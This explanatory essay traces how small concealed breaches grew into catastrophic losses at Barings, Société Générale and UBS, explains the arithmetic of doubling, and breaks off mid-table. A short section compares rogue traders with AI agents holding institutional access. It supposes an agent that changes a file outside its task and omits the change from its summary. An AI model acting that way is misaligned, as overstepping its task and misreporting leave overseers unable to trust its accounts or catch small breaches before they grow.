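# Rogue traders and the growth of small concealed breaches into catastrophic losses

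## What a rogue trader is and how a bank checks its traders

A rogue trader is an employee who makes trades with the firm's money beyond his authority and hides them from the firm. The best-known cases are Nick Leeson, who in 1995 brought down Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old; Jérôme Kerviel, whose trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008; and Kweku Adoboli, who lost $2.25 billion at the London branch of the Swiss bank UBS in 2011. All three began with breaches far smaller than the ones that made them famous and put false entries into their banks' records.

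A rogue trader is one who takes risks that his bank's rules forbid, whether he makes or loses money. A trader who loses a fortune within his limits is not one, because his bank agreed to carry that bet and can see it in its books. In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, Keith (2012), the judge at Adoboli's trial, noted that the jury had convicted Adoboli of fraud even for an early period in which his trading caused the bank no provable loss. Keith told him that a rogue trader is distinguished by the fact that "he ignores the rules designed to manage risk". The textbook chapter *Rogue Trading* similarly defines rogue trading as betting beyond a trader's limits or mandate, and adds that it often involves concealment. There was concealment at Barings, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presenting the official inquiry to Parliament, blamed "unauthorised and concealed trading activities"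 (Hansard, 1995).

A rogue trader also differs from a thief. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, divides "internal fraud" into two groups. The first is unauthorised activity, such as deliberately failing to report a transaction or deliberately misstating the value of a position. The second is theft and fraud, which includes embezzlement, bribes and forgery. A single case can involve both groups. Société Générale's inspectors reported in *Mission Green* (2008) that they had found no sign of embezzlement by Kerviel, but they counted seven forged e-mails. They also observed that his hidden trades raised the earnings he declared, and with them the bonus he could hope for. Keith accepted that Adoboli mainly wanted to make profits for UBS, and that the bonus and promotion were secondary. Traders like these stand to gain through the bank's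 success and do not mean to harm it.

### Positions, hedges and margin

Most of the losses in the three cases came from index futures. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. An index future is based on a share index, such as Japan's Nikkei 225. Since nobody can deliver an index, the two sides settle the difference in cash.

If an index stands at 10,000 and a contract on it is worth €10 per point, one contract carries the same exposure as €100,000 of shares. A trader who buys 100 contracts has a position of €10 million and makes or loses €1,000 with every point the index moves. This position is directional because it gains only if the index rises and no other position offsets it.

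The exchange requires only a deposit, known as margin, of perhaps 5 per cent of the €10 million position, or €500,000. The ratio of the position to the deposit is the leverage, here 20 to 1. If the index falls by 2 per cent, the trader has lost €200,000, or 40 per cent of the deposit, and the exchange makes a margin call, a demand for cash to cover the risk or losses on open contracts. A fall of 5 per cent uses up the whole deposit. After a fall of 10 per cent, the firm is liable for the full loss of €1 million, twice its deposit.

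Now let the trader hedge, which means making a second trade that offsets the risk of the first. On another exchange the same future happens to stand at 10,010, and he sells 100 contracts there. Whatever the index does afterwards, he keeps the gap of 10 points:

| Index at the end | Contracts bought at 10,000 | Contracts sold at 10,010 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | −€1,000,000 | +€1,010,000 | +€10,000 |
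| 10,000 | €0 | +€10,000 | +€10,000 |
| 11,000 | +€1,000,000 | −€990,000 | +€10,000 |

Arbitrage means buying in one place and selling in another to profit from a small difference in price. In *Doubling*, the finance scholars Brown and Steenbeek describe the trade that Barings wanted from Leeson as arbitrage between Nikkei futures in Singapore and Osaka. The profit on each deal is tiny, so the volumes have to be large. Each exchange also requires its own deposit, because neither gives credit for the offsetting half of the trade on the other. An arbitrage desk can therefore need a lot of cash even though it takes very little risk.

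Suppose, finally, that the trader buys the first 100 contracts and only pretends to sell the second 100. He types the sale into the bank's system, but no one outside the bank has agreed to it. The bank's risk report shows the position in the last column of the table, but the bank actually holds the position in the second column. In February 2008, a special committee of Société Générale's board described Kerviel's trading this way, as real directional positions masked by fictitious trades in the opposite direction.

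### Three jobs with little risk in them

Barings authorised Leeson to trade actively only as part of "switching" between the two exchanges, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), and its managers thought this low-risk because it involved no open positions. (The Reserve Bank uses "switching" for the arbitrage itself. Brown and Steenbeek keep the word for a neighbouring business, in which Barings filled a client's order on the cheaper exchange, charged something near the dearer price and kept the difference.)

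Kerviel worked with turbo warrants. In the usual version, a client who expects a share to rise pays the difference between its current price and a lower, fixed price. The bank finances the rest and buys the share as its hedge. If the share falls to a set barrier, the warrant ends and the bank sells the share. Operational risk is the risk of loss through failures of people, systems or procedures, and Kerviel's superiors believed that turbos carried less of it than anything else on the desk.

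Adoboli fits the pattern less well. His desk traded shares, futures and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. It also had a mandate for proprietary trading, or betting the bank's own money, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS over the affair. Some directional risk was therefore part of the job, but the bank capped it. From 2011 the desk could hold a net exposure of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day.

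A risk limit is the largest exposure a trader or desk may hold. Banks commonly measure this exposure net, meaning after subtracting hedges. Société Générale set a limit of €125 million for Kerviel's desk. A desk can buy and sell billions and stay far below such a limit, provided that the hedges exist.

A low-risk job offers a rogue trader better cover than a risky one. At Barings, the authorised business already involved huge positions, several subsidiaries and deposits on two exchanges. This "camouflage", as the Reserve Bank of Australia calls it, helps to explain why large volumes and large demands for cash alarmed nobody in London. Kerviel and Adoboli also knew their banks' checks from earlier jobs. The CFA Institute notes that both had worked in the back office, which confirms, settles and records trades, before they joined the front office, where the trading happens.

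### One honest trade and its checks

The safeguards against all this are old. The Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), a handbook for American bank examiners, describes them one by one. Their purpose is easiest to see if we follow the arbitrage above as an honest trader would carry it out.

Before a trader makes any deals, he has a list of what he may trade and limits that the board of directors has approved. When he buys on one exchange and sells on another, he enters a ticket for each trade. The ticket shows the time, and often a serial number, so that someone can later reconstruct the day's trades and notice missing tickets. A unit outside the trading room checks the daily reports for breaches of limits. If he needs to exceed a limit, a manager has to approve it in writing beforehand.

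The next check is confirmation, in which the other party to the trade sends its own version of the terms directly to the back office, where staff compare it with the ticket. They enter every discrepancy in a register, and an officer independent of the traders resolves it. The Federal Reserve tells examiners to look for trades that have gone more than 15 days without a confirmation, and adds that a much shorter delay may be cause for concern in some markets. Confirmation is probably the hardest check to defeat directly, because a fictitious trade has no other party to confirm it. Kerviel avoided it by cancelling his false trades before any confirmation was due.

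When the trade settles, one person makes the accounting entries and another, with a separate reporting line, handles the payments. The front office has no part in monitoring margin. The Association of Corporate Treasurers points out that a rogue trader can hide his deals from colleagues but not from the firms he deals with, so each deal must eventually be settled, and if it has lost money the bank must pay.

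In a reconciliation, someone who had no part in the trade compares records that should agree, such as the front office's list of positions, the back office's ledger, and statements from exchanges and brokers. A mismatch is called a break, which the FSA defines as an item that fails to reconcile between two systems or two counterparties. Many breaks have innocent causes, such as a mistyped price or a late entry. A false trade also produces a break, which is hard for the bank to distinguish from an innocent one at first.

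The profit report comes last. The bank revalues each position at current market prices, which should come from a source the trader cannot influence, and calculates how much the trader has made. At UBS, a team called Product Control had to understand and validate this figure. The trade in the example should show a profit of €10,000. A profit of €500,000 from the same trade should worry the bank about as much as a loss would, because a hedged position cannot earn that much.

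Whoever starts a trade must not confirm it, revalue it, enter it in the ledger or settle a dispute about it. Barings had broken this rule in Singapore, where Leeson ran both the front and back offices. Banks also add further layers of checks. UBS counted three "lines of defence". The first was the desk's supervisors and the Operations Division, which confirmed and reconciled trades. The second was the finance, risk and compliance staff, and the third was the internal auditors. American examiners also ask whether every employee takes two consecutive weeks of holiday a year, because a concealment that needs daily upkeep is difficult to maintain while away.

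### The three cases and the usual explanation

Each man got past these checks for between two and a half and three years.

| Trader and bank | Years | Authorised job | Final loss | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson, Barings | 1992–1995 | Arbitrage in Japanese futures between Singapore and Osaka | £927 million | Administrators took over the bank on 26 February 1995; Leeson went to prison in Singapore |
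| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | 2005–2008 | Dealing in turbo warrants and hedging them | €4.9 billion | The bank discovered his position on 20 January 2008 and closed it over the next three days; a French court later convicted him |
| Kweku Adoboli, UBS | 2008–2011 | Trading exchange-traded funds, shares and futures within net limits | $2.25 billion | Police arrested him in September 2011; he received seven years in prison |

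Leeson was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, according to the Institute of Enterprise Risk Practitioners' *Corporate Governance scandals*, and was released early, in 1999. Barings had lost £827 million by 27 February 1995, and the cost of closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. Société Générale's net loss of €4.9 billion was a €6.4 billion loss in January 2008 less a hidden profit of €1.5 billion from the year before. The FSA rounds UBS's loss up to $2.3 billion.

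Writers on rogue trading tend to tell the same story, which *The Rogue's Path*, an article on operational risk, presents as the mechanism behind many cases. A trader holds an open position without permission and hides it with fake trades or by keeping it out of the bank's systems. When the position goes bad, it grows rapidly until he can no longer hide it. In the fullest version of the story, the trader commits a small breach, conceals it, and makes a bigger bet to recover the loss before the scheme collapses.

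That is a claim about causes, and it could be wrong in several ways. The first breach may not have been so small. Ambition may have driven the growth, with concealment only making it possible. Kerviel ended 2007 hiding an enormous gain, which chasing losses does not obviously explain. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. *Rogue Trading* remarks that when the press reports a case, the loss has usually grown too large for the bank to hide. A trader who exceeds his limit, covers it up, gets lucky and stops will rarely face an official inquiry. We can therefore learn from three disasters how a small breach grows, but not how often this happens.

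### Why compare a trader with an AI agent?

The cases are also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Mild misalignment is when an agent's behaviour departs slightly or occasionally from what its developers and users intend, without any plan to cause great harm. For example, an agent might change a file outside its task and leave the change out of its summary. Institutional access is permission to act inside an organisation's systems, such as its accounts, records and code.

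A rogue trader is roughly the human version of this combination. Adoboli's access was genuine, and Keith thought it obvious that he had not meant to cause UBS any loss. How close the likeness is depends on why the breaches grew. If the main causes were in the situation, where one person could alter the records and losses eventually came due, an agent in the same situation might act the same way. There is less reason to expect this of software if the main causes were personal, whether fear of disgrace or the "strong streak of the gambler" that Keith saw in Adoboli.

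## Barings, 1992 to 1995: losses hidden in an error account

Nick Leeson joined Barings in London in 1989 as a settlements clerk, so he too learned how a bank records trades before he made any. According to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*, he moved to Singapore in April 1992, passed a trading exam in June, and was one of two traders when the bank's subsidiary there began dealing on SIMEX, the local futures exchange, in July. Barings put him in charge of both trading and settlement. Brown and Steenbeek explain that its managers saw no need to separate the two because the office was meant only to carry out client orders passed on by other Barings companies. By early 1993 the office was also trading for the bank itself, and the arbitrage with Osaka followed.

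Most of what we know comes from two official inquiries. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) appeared in London that July. Three months later two accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, reported as inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry. The British inquiry had weaker evidence. The Chancellor told Parliament that Leeson had declined to talk to the British investigators and that legal obstacles had kept them from seeing many Singapore documents (Hansard, 1995).

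The table compares the profits Leeson reported with his real results. The figures up to 27 February 1995 come from the British inquiry, as reproduced in *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse. The 1992 loss is the difference between two of its totals.

| Period | Profit he reported | True result | Hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1992 | not given | −£2 million | £2 million |
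| 1993 | +£8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | +£28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | +£18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |
| Closing the remaining positions | none | about −£100 million | £927 million |

The hidden loss grew roughly tenfold in 1993, ninefold in 1994 and fourfold in eight weeks of 1995.

### The clerk's mistake

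In a German prison, Leeson gave the broadcaster David Frost his own version of how the hidden losses began. He said that one Friday in September 1992, an inexperienced woman helping out on the phones sold 20 futures contracts she should have bought, a mistake that cost £20,000. She was crying when the team met afterwards, and Leeson did not want her to lose her job, so he put the trade into an error account numbered 88888. *Leeson used secret account to protect staff* (Hellier, 1995) quotes him as saying that this was the first trade to go there.

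Brokers routinely use an error account for mistaken trades, closing the position the same day and booking the small gain or loss. In an interview reported in The Independent's *'Act of kindness' led to Barings' fall*, Leeson said that London had asked for this one so that mistakes on a busy trading floor would not attract British regulators. He said the account fell dormant after a couple of months, when London decided to handle errors itself, and that he later revived it without telling his superiors.

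The records don't fit that explanation well. Leeson opened the account on 3 July 1992, two days after the office started trading, and booked the first transaction the same day. On or around 8 July, he had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports sent electronically to London. In that first month, 2,051 contracts passed through the account. If all of these were errors, they amount to about a hundred mistakes as large as the clerk's, or fifty if we count the trade that closes each one. The Singapore inspectors concluded that he could never have meant it to serve solely as an error account. Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* quotes them as writing that its positions were "large from the outset".

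By the end of September, the month of the clerk's mistake, the account had lost S$8.8 million (roughly £3 million), about 150 times what Leeson says the mistake cost.

Leeson hid the account from Barings' London office two months before the mistake he says he was covering up, so the mistake cannot explain why he hid it. Other parts of his story may still be true. The London office may well have wanted an error account, and a clerk may well have sold 20 contracts by accident.

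The British inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives. The governor of the Bank of England saw no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally, according to The Herald, although Leeson's bosses proposed to pay him a bonus of $720,000 for 1994, a year in which he lost £185 million. Brown and Steenbeek think that in 1993 he used the error account mainly to produce profits in the official accounts, which made him look like a star. On this evidence, the first breach was small only in comparison with the last, because an office with two traders had lost about £3 million in three months on unauthorised trades.

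### Hiding a position every day and a loss every month

Leeson first booked most of his unauthorised trades in the accounts of Barings' London and Tokyo companies. If he had left them there overnight, those companies would have seen unhedged positions beyond their risk limits. So about thirty seconds before the market closed, he made offsetting trades that moved the contracts into account 88888. The reports to London and Tokyo then showed no unhedged position.

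These transfers were often real trades. An exchange member that held a buy order from one customer and a sell order from another could match them itself in a cross trade. It first had to call out the price three times on the floor, in case another member wanted the deal. Leeson falsified the records of these trades afterwards in the settlement system.

On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from the Tokyo arbitrage account at 17,810. On Leeson's instructions, the settlements staff recorded an average price of 18,815. Each contract was worth ¥500 per index point, so the extra 1,005 points gave the arbitrage account a false profit of about ¥1.5 billion, or nearly £10 million, and account 88888 a matching loss. The settlements staff also split the trade into several smaller ones at different prices, so that staff in Tokyo would mistake it for a day of successful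 arbitrage.

He also had staff enter fictitious trades, which they reversed the next morning. These reduced the margin that SIMEX demanded. The inspectors worked through an example, which Brown and Steenbeek reproduce:

| | Without the false trade | With the false trade |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts sold by a client | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Contracts bought by account 88888 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Fictitious sale by account 88888 | none | 26,000 |
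| Bought contracts reported to SIMEX | 27,000 | 1,000 |
| Sold contracts, as SIMEX works them out | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Contracts on which SIMEX charges margin | 57,000 | 5,000 |

SIMEX charged margin on the sum of bought and sold contracts. In the honest version, that sum is 57,000. In the false version, Barings reports only 1,000 bought contracts. SIMEX's own records presumably show that the firm's customers sold 3,000 more contracts than they bought that day, so the exchange adds 3,000 to the 1,000 to get 4,000 sold contracts, and asks for margin on 5,000 in total. The single false entry cuts the charge by more than nine tenths, although Barings' risk is the same.

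Leeson had to hide the loss itself less often. He told Frost that the subsidiary drew up a balance sheet once a month, "so the concealment only had to occur once a month." His methods appear in Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a High Court judgment on the subsidiary's claim against its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche. At the end of September 1992, Leeson had Barings in London send a payment. It arrived on 1 October, but he recorded it as received on 30 September, which brought the account to zero. He did the same in December. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made on the last day of the month and reversed the next day.

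At the end of some months and years, Leeson filled the gap by selling options, which he had no authority to do. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell at a fixed price later. The seller receives a premium immediately but has to pay out later if the market moves in the buyer's favour. Leeson mostly sold straddles, which combine an option to buy and an option to sell at the same price. If the Nikkei stayed near that price, he kept both premiums, but a large move either way could cost him far more than he had received.

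An option premium is payment for taking a risk, and the seller cannot count it as profit while the risk is still open. Leeson set the premiums against his losses anyway. In his memoir, *Rogue Trader*, excerpted in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* (1996), he writes that at the end of 1993 the premiums exactly matched the loss he had to hide. The account stood at zero, but hiding the loss had added a new exposure that Barings knew nothing about.

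Even if every pound of profit that Leeson reported came out of account 88888, the false prices would explain only £9 million of the £21 million lost in 1993 and £56 million of the £827 million lost by the end. He must have lost nearly all the rest in the market.

### July 1993

In the spring of 1993 Leeson was losing money and kept raising his bets to win it back. In July the market rose sharply and turned a loss of £6 million into a profit. He writes that he was so happy he thought he would never go through such tension again. The following Monday morning he "had to use the 88888 account again", and he adds that "it became an addiction."

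Leeson had probably recovered his losses, or come close, at some point in the middle of that year, though the details come from him and they vary. He told Frost that the account was in credit by May and that he went on using it to conceal his colleagues' errors. The High Court summary describes his trading on the account as consistently loss-making, which is hard to reconcile with a month in profit. But Brown and Steenbeek write that he always recovered his losses until October 1993, and the British year-end figures are compatible with a recovery in the summer. Leeson also had some reason to leave the episode out, since it undermines his best excuse.

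If so, the wish to escape his losses cannot be the whole explanation. He could have closed the account that week and nobody would have found out. One reason to keep it open was that his reputation depended on it. Barings believed he was earning millions from arbitrage, and he needed somewhere to put the losses that made those earnings look real. Without account 88888, his reported profits would have shrunk, and his managers might have asked why. He had also just learned that holding on and betting more could work. "I'd pulled back a large position simply by holding my nerve", he writes.

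The explanation that Leeson was trying to escape his losses fits the period after October 1993 better. The losses mounted, and by the end of the year they were far larger than any he had recovered from before. He may well have started for one reason and continued for another. A bank that assumes every rogue trader is desperate would have missed him in the summer of 1993, when he had no reason to be.

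### What Barings could see

The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that an internal memo of 25 March 1992, written before Leeson arrived in Singapore, showed that the firm knew of the dangers. Over the next three years, its managers had many more chances to notice that something was wrong.

The clearest warning sign was Leeson's requests for money from London. SIMEX required his office to collect more margin from customers than it had to deposit, and at first he used the surplus to cover his losses. By early 1994 the surplus was no longer enough, and he began asking London for dollars without linking them to particular clients. He said that arbitrage needed separate deposits on two exchanges, which was true. He also said that SIMEX demanded "advance" margin during the day, and that clients in other time zones could not pay in time.

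Barings' London office paid the margin requests. From November 1994 they were usually for a round sum, split equally between margin for clients and margin for the bank's own positions. The British investigators thought it "beyond all possibility" that the two amounts would match on most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, had noticed the pattern and blamed poor bookkeeping. Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlements in London, recalled that staff joked about sending somebody's mother out to run the department.

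On paper, Barings was lending over £300 million to clients whose collateral came to about £31 million. Its credit committee never formally considered this lending. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995), in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, report from documents prepared for the bank's administrators that the sums nobody could reconcile rose from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995. The £22 million almost exactly matches the loss in account 88888 at the end of 1993. Anyone who had traced the discrepancy to its source then would probably have found the account while the bank could easily afford the loss.

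The profits should also have raised suspicions. Low-risk arbitrage should earn little, and richer rivals with bigger trading teams had the same opportunity. Yet in 1994 the group that included Leeson's business reported five times its planned profit. Peter Baring, the chairman, told investigators that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Senior managers believed that most of the arbitrage profit came from Nikkei futures, although about five sixths of it supposedly came from Japanese government bonds.

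In the summer of 1994 Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore. They called Leeson's control of trading and settlement "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the banks. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop at once, but Leeson continued to do all of them. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, and senior managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

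The judge in the Deloitte case took a milder view of Leeson's double role, holding that it was usual among small brokers in Singapore and added only slightly to the risk of unauthorised trading. He was considering what an outside auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, and he has a point, because plenty of brokers worked this way without collapsing. But the double role was essential to how Leeson hid his trades, because he needed settlements staff who would change a price or enter a false sale when he told them to.

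The same judge found that the auditors had been negligent in accepting the payment of 1 October 1992 as September's money. If they had investigated it, they would have uncovered the account when the loss was about £3 million.

### January 1995

At the end of 1994 Leeson could not sell enough options to cover the loss. He was ¥7.78 billion (about £50 million) short, and he invented an option trade to fill the gap. When the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, examined the accounts in January, they found that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, apparently owed Barings this sum.

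Leeson told the auditors a story about an option trade between that firm and Barings, and supported it with documents he had made with scissors, glue and a fax machine. The auditors accepted the documents, and Leeson writes that he "had created pounds 50m".

Managers at Barings also heard a second explanation for the gap, that somebody had paid the wrong firm by mistake. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster*, traces how this explanation passed through the management. Peter Norris, chief executive of the investment bank, called the gap an "operational error" on 6 February. The risk committee heard the same two days later, and the head of group risk repeated it to the management committee on 13 February. Either explanation should have alarmed them, because an option deal would have broken Leeson's mandate, and a £50 million payment to the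 wrong firm would have meant that the back office was not working.

SIMEX had meanwhile written to Jones on 11 January to ask about a margin shortfall of some $116 million in account 88888, which it cited by number. Its system listed the account as a customer's. SIMEX added that Barings seemed to be financing this customer's margin, which the exchange's rules forbade. Jones let Leeson draft the reply. Nobody tried to find out who the customer was, and the operational heads in London never received a copy of SIMEX's letter.

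### Kobe and the last five weeks

An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, when the Nikkei was at 19,350. Leeson had no net position in Nikkei futures in account 88888 that day, but he had a very large number of straddles, including 34,400 options he had sold in November and December. The straddles would pay off only if the index stayed in its range of roughly 19,000 to 20,000.

By Friday the Nikkei had slipped to 18,950, and Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts. On Monday the index fell by about 1,000 points. At ¥500 a point, the new contracts lost around ¥5.4 billion, or some £35 million. He held 27,158 contracts by 27 January. By 22 February he held over 60,000, and every further fall of 100 points cost Barings about £20 million. Brown and Steenbeek tested the trading data statistically and conclude that he was doubling, which means increasing his bets after losses to try to recover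 them.

Nobody is sure why Leeson started buying that Friday. He may have thought the market had overreacted, or he may have hoped to push the index back up and rescue his straddles, since he had become a dominant buyer on SIMEX. He was certainly not hedging, because a trader who has sold straddles and fears a fall would sell futures, not buy them. If he was trying to protect the straddles, his earlier concealment led directly to the final bet, because he had sold the options partly to hide old losses.

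Until then he had been betting that the market would stay calm. Now he also had a position that lost money whenever the market fell, and he was betting against Japanese bonds, which rose. His losses fluctuated, and at one point in early February he had recovered everything lost since the start of the year, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. "There were days when I made pounds 50m", he told Frost, admitting that he remembered those days more easily than the others.

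Then every market moved against Leeson at once. *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* (Davis, 1995) puts his losses in the last three weeks at £547 million, including £278 million in five days and £144 million in a single day. In January and February, Barings' London and Tokyo offices sent him another $835 million.

The Singapore inspectors calculated that the losses at the end of January were a quarter of the eventual total, and thought that Barings could probably have averted collapse by acting at any time up to February. Other figures are reasonably consistent with this. A quarter of the eventual £927 million is £232 million, which is a little above the £208 million lost by the end of December and below the group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

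*Not Just One Man* argues instead that Leeson had made the bank's collapse inevitable by the end of January, with an unauthorised exposure of about 30,000 Nikkei contracts. The objection is fair because the inspectors' fraction covers only what he had already lost. Anyone who found the account on 31 January would still have had to close a huge position in a nervous market, along with the bonds and the straddles. But closing the positions that remained after 27 February, when he held roughly twice as many Nikkei contracts, cost about £100 million. If closing the January positions had cost even that much, Barings would have had very little capital left but might not have been insolvent. The inspectors' view seems more likely, though not by a wide margin.

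On 23 February a settlements clerk on loan from London asked Leeson about a discrepancy. Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital, left the office, and fled with her to Kuala Lumpur that night. His colleagues at first feared he had embezzled money. They found account 88888 the next day.

### What the managers knew

The two official reports agree about what Leeson did but disagree about his superiors. The British inquiry blamed serious failures of control and "managerial confusion". It said the managers did not know what he was doing because nobody took responsibility for him and nobody analysed the information London already had. Account 88888 had remained in the margin file that Singapore sent to London.

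The inspectors in Singapore went further, accusing Norris and James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, of concealing the significance of the £50 million gap and discouraging an independent investigation. They also alleged that Norris had tried to keep the matter from other directors and out of the auditors' letters. Both men denied it, but the inspectors were "unable to accept their denials", according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. The inspectors suggested that Norris had a motive because he had taken over the securities company after losses under his predecessor and would not have wanted a larger failure to come out.

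The inspectors thought it "hardly crucial" whether the managers had known of account 88888. In their view, the managers could have learned of it whenever they chose to look, and could have stayed ignorant only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". The inspectors noted that the same managers found the account within hours of Leeson's disappearance.

The British finding is weak evidence that there was no cover-up, because there were many documents the investigators never saw. No criminal court tested the accusation in the Singapore finding. In June 1996, Singapore's commercial crime agency, the Commercial Affairs Department, dropped its investigation of four men, including two of Leeson's supervisors, for lack of grounds. Ron Baker headed Leeson's product group and had his own reputation to defend. He told a parliamentary committee that year that senior managers had known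 of the £50 million fraud since early January and had hidden it from him, according to the South China Morning Post.

The alleged cover-up concerns only a gap in the accounts during the last weeks, but Leeson lost about three quarters of the money in those weeks. The inspectors did not accuse anyone of joining in his trading.

The High Court reduced the damages that Deloitte owed to reflect the bank's own share of the blame, including Leeson's conduct. The judge cut them by 50 per cent for losses up to mid-August 1993, by 60 per cent for the rest of that year, and by 80 per cent from January to the end of April 1994. He held that the auditors were not liable for later losses, because by then the bank's London office was funding the fraud and should have investigated it.

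## The arithmetic of betting to win losses back

Leeson bought more as the market fell, much like a gambler using the old system of doubling his bet after each loss. Betting on a fair coin, the gambler starts with 1 unit and, if he keeps losing, bets 2, then 4, then 8. After three losses he is down 7 units, so winning 8 on the fourth toss puts him 1 unit ahead. He then starts again with a bet of 1.

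With unlimited credit he would always win his unit in the end, but real gamblers run out of money. If he has to stop after n losses in a row, he has lost 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, which adds up to 2ⁿ − 1 units. This happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and every other cycle wins 1 unit. His expected gain per cycle is therefore

(1 − 1/2ⁿ) × 1 − (1/2ⁿ) × (2ⁿ − 1) = 0

*Deep Learning for Asset Bubbles Detection* (2020), which uses doubling as an example in probability theory, likewise finds that the game stays fair over any finite number of tosses. According to a theorem in the mathematics text *Random Walks and Electric Networks*, a fair game also stays fair whatever rule the player uses to decide when to stop, provided that the world's money is finite and he must stop once he has won all of it or owes that much.

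### Four losses or ten

Suppose the gambler can hide his losses and keep going until he has lost ten times in a row. In each cycle he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing 1,023 units. His chance of getting through k cycles without this loss is (1,023/1,024)^k, which falls to one half after about 710 cycles.

Now suppose that a supervisor sees the losing bets and stops him after the fourth, when he is 15 units down.

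| | Stopped after 4 losses | Stopped after 10 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a losing cycle | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Cost of a losing cycle | 15 | 1,023 |
| Average number of winning cycles in 1,024 | 960 | 1,023 |
| Average number of losing cycles in 1,024 | 64 | 1 |
| Expected gain | 0 | 0 |
| Cycles until a losing one is more likely than not | 11 | 710 |

Concealment leaves the average result unchanged, but it replaces frequent small losses with a rare huge one. A bank with 500 units of capital can survive losses of 15, and learns something about its trader from each one, but it cannot survive a loss of 1,023. The coin-toss example also makes doubling look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of closing a huge position quickly.

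In a futures market, the trader doubles his position, which reduces how far the price must recover to clear his loss. In the earlier example, he bought 100 contracts at 10,000, each worth €10 a point. The index falls by 100 points, he loses €100,000, and he buys another 100 contracts. A rise of 50 points would now clear the loss. If the index falls by 100 points twice more and he doubles each time, he has 800 contracts and a loss of €700,000, but still needs a rise of less than 90 points. If he had kept his original 100 contracts, he would have lost €300,000 but would need the index to regain all 300 points.

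That makes doubling both tempting and expensive. At 5 per cent, the deposit on the first 100 contracts was €500,000. The deposit on the 800 contracts was almost €3.9 million, on top of the €700,000 already lost. The trader's need for cash therefore grows much faster than the market falls, and he can keep doubling only as long as somebody sends him money.

### Why a doubler looks skilful

If the ten-loss gambler plays 250 cycles in a year, he has a 78 per cent chance of winning every one. A bank with a hundred such traders would expect 78 of them to end the year with perfect records that owe nothing to skill. Brown and Steenbeek stress that a doubler earns high and steady returns before his big loss, so his results look like evidence of talent until he fails.

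The gambler loses as many single tosses as he wins, so his record looks perfect only to someone who sees just the completed cycles. Hiding the losing bets until he has won them back lets him keep betting and also makes him look better. Leeson's superiors were also judging him by a record without the losing bets, although he needed false prices as well to produce his profits. In February 1995, the month the bank failed, Michael Killian, his boss in London, called him a "turbo arbitrageur".

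Fund managers can produce the same kind of record without doubling. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe an unskilled manager who sells options that cost him dearly only if the market falls below a chosen level. He adds the premiums to his fund's ordinary return. In a given year he can multiply that return by a factor x with a probability of at least 1/x, but otherwise he loses the whole fund. His chance of beating the market by 10 per cent a year for five years is therefore at least 1/1.1⁵, or 62 per cent. In the meantime he earns fees and attracts customers just as a skilled manager would. Foster and Young add that the investors fare much the same whether he is a con artist or sincerely believes that he can outsmart the market.

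Success then leads to larger bets. If the bank lets our gambler bet ten times as much after 300 winning cycles, he will lose 10,230 units in his next run of ten losses, having won only 300. If it gives him enough credit to survive a tenth loss but not an eleventh, it halves the chance of disaster but doubles the size of the loss. Brown and Steenbeek worry that a doubler may become too big for his firm or the market's regulators to let him fail. Barings' Singapore office was the second-largest trader on SIMEX in December 1994 and the largest by the end of February 1995. By then Leeson held 49 per cent of all open Nikkei contracts for March delivery.

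Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that managers can still exploit bonus contracts that postpone payment or let investors reclaim it, unless the managers' positions and strategies are visible.

### Did Leeson really double?

Brown and Steenbeek tested this in two ways, first by looking for signs of a doubler in the whole market's trading. They had daily prices and volumes from January 1992 to 1995 for the products Leeson traded, and every price quoted on SIMEX, but not the size of each trade.

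Leeson was betting on Japanese shares and against government bonds, so Brown and Steenbeek measured how well each day had gone for him by subtracting the return on bond futures from the return on Nikkei futures. They then ran a linear regression to test whether this figure predicted the number of contracts traded on SIMEX the next day. If a large trader was doubling, volume should rise after his bad days but not after his good ones.

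The table converts their estimates for Nikkei futures into contracts. The t-statistic, shown without its sign, is the estimate divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Period | Change in volume after a good day of 1 per cent | Change in volume after a bad day of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
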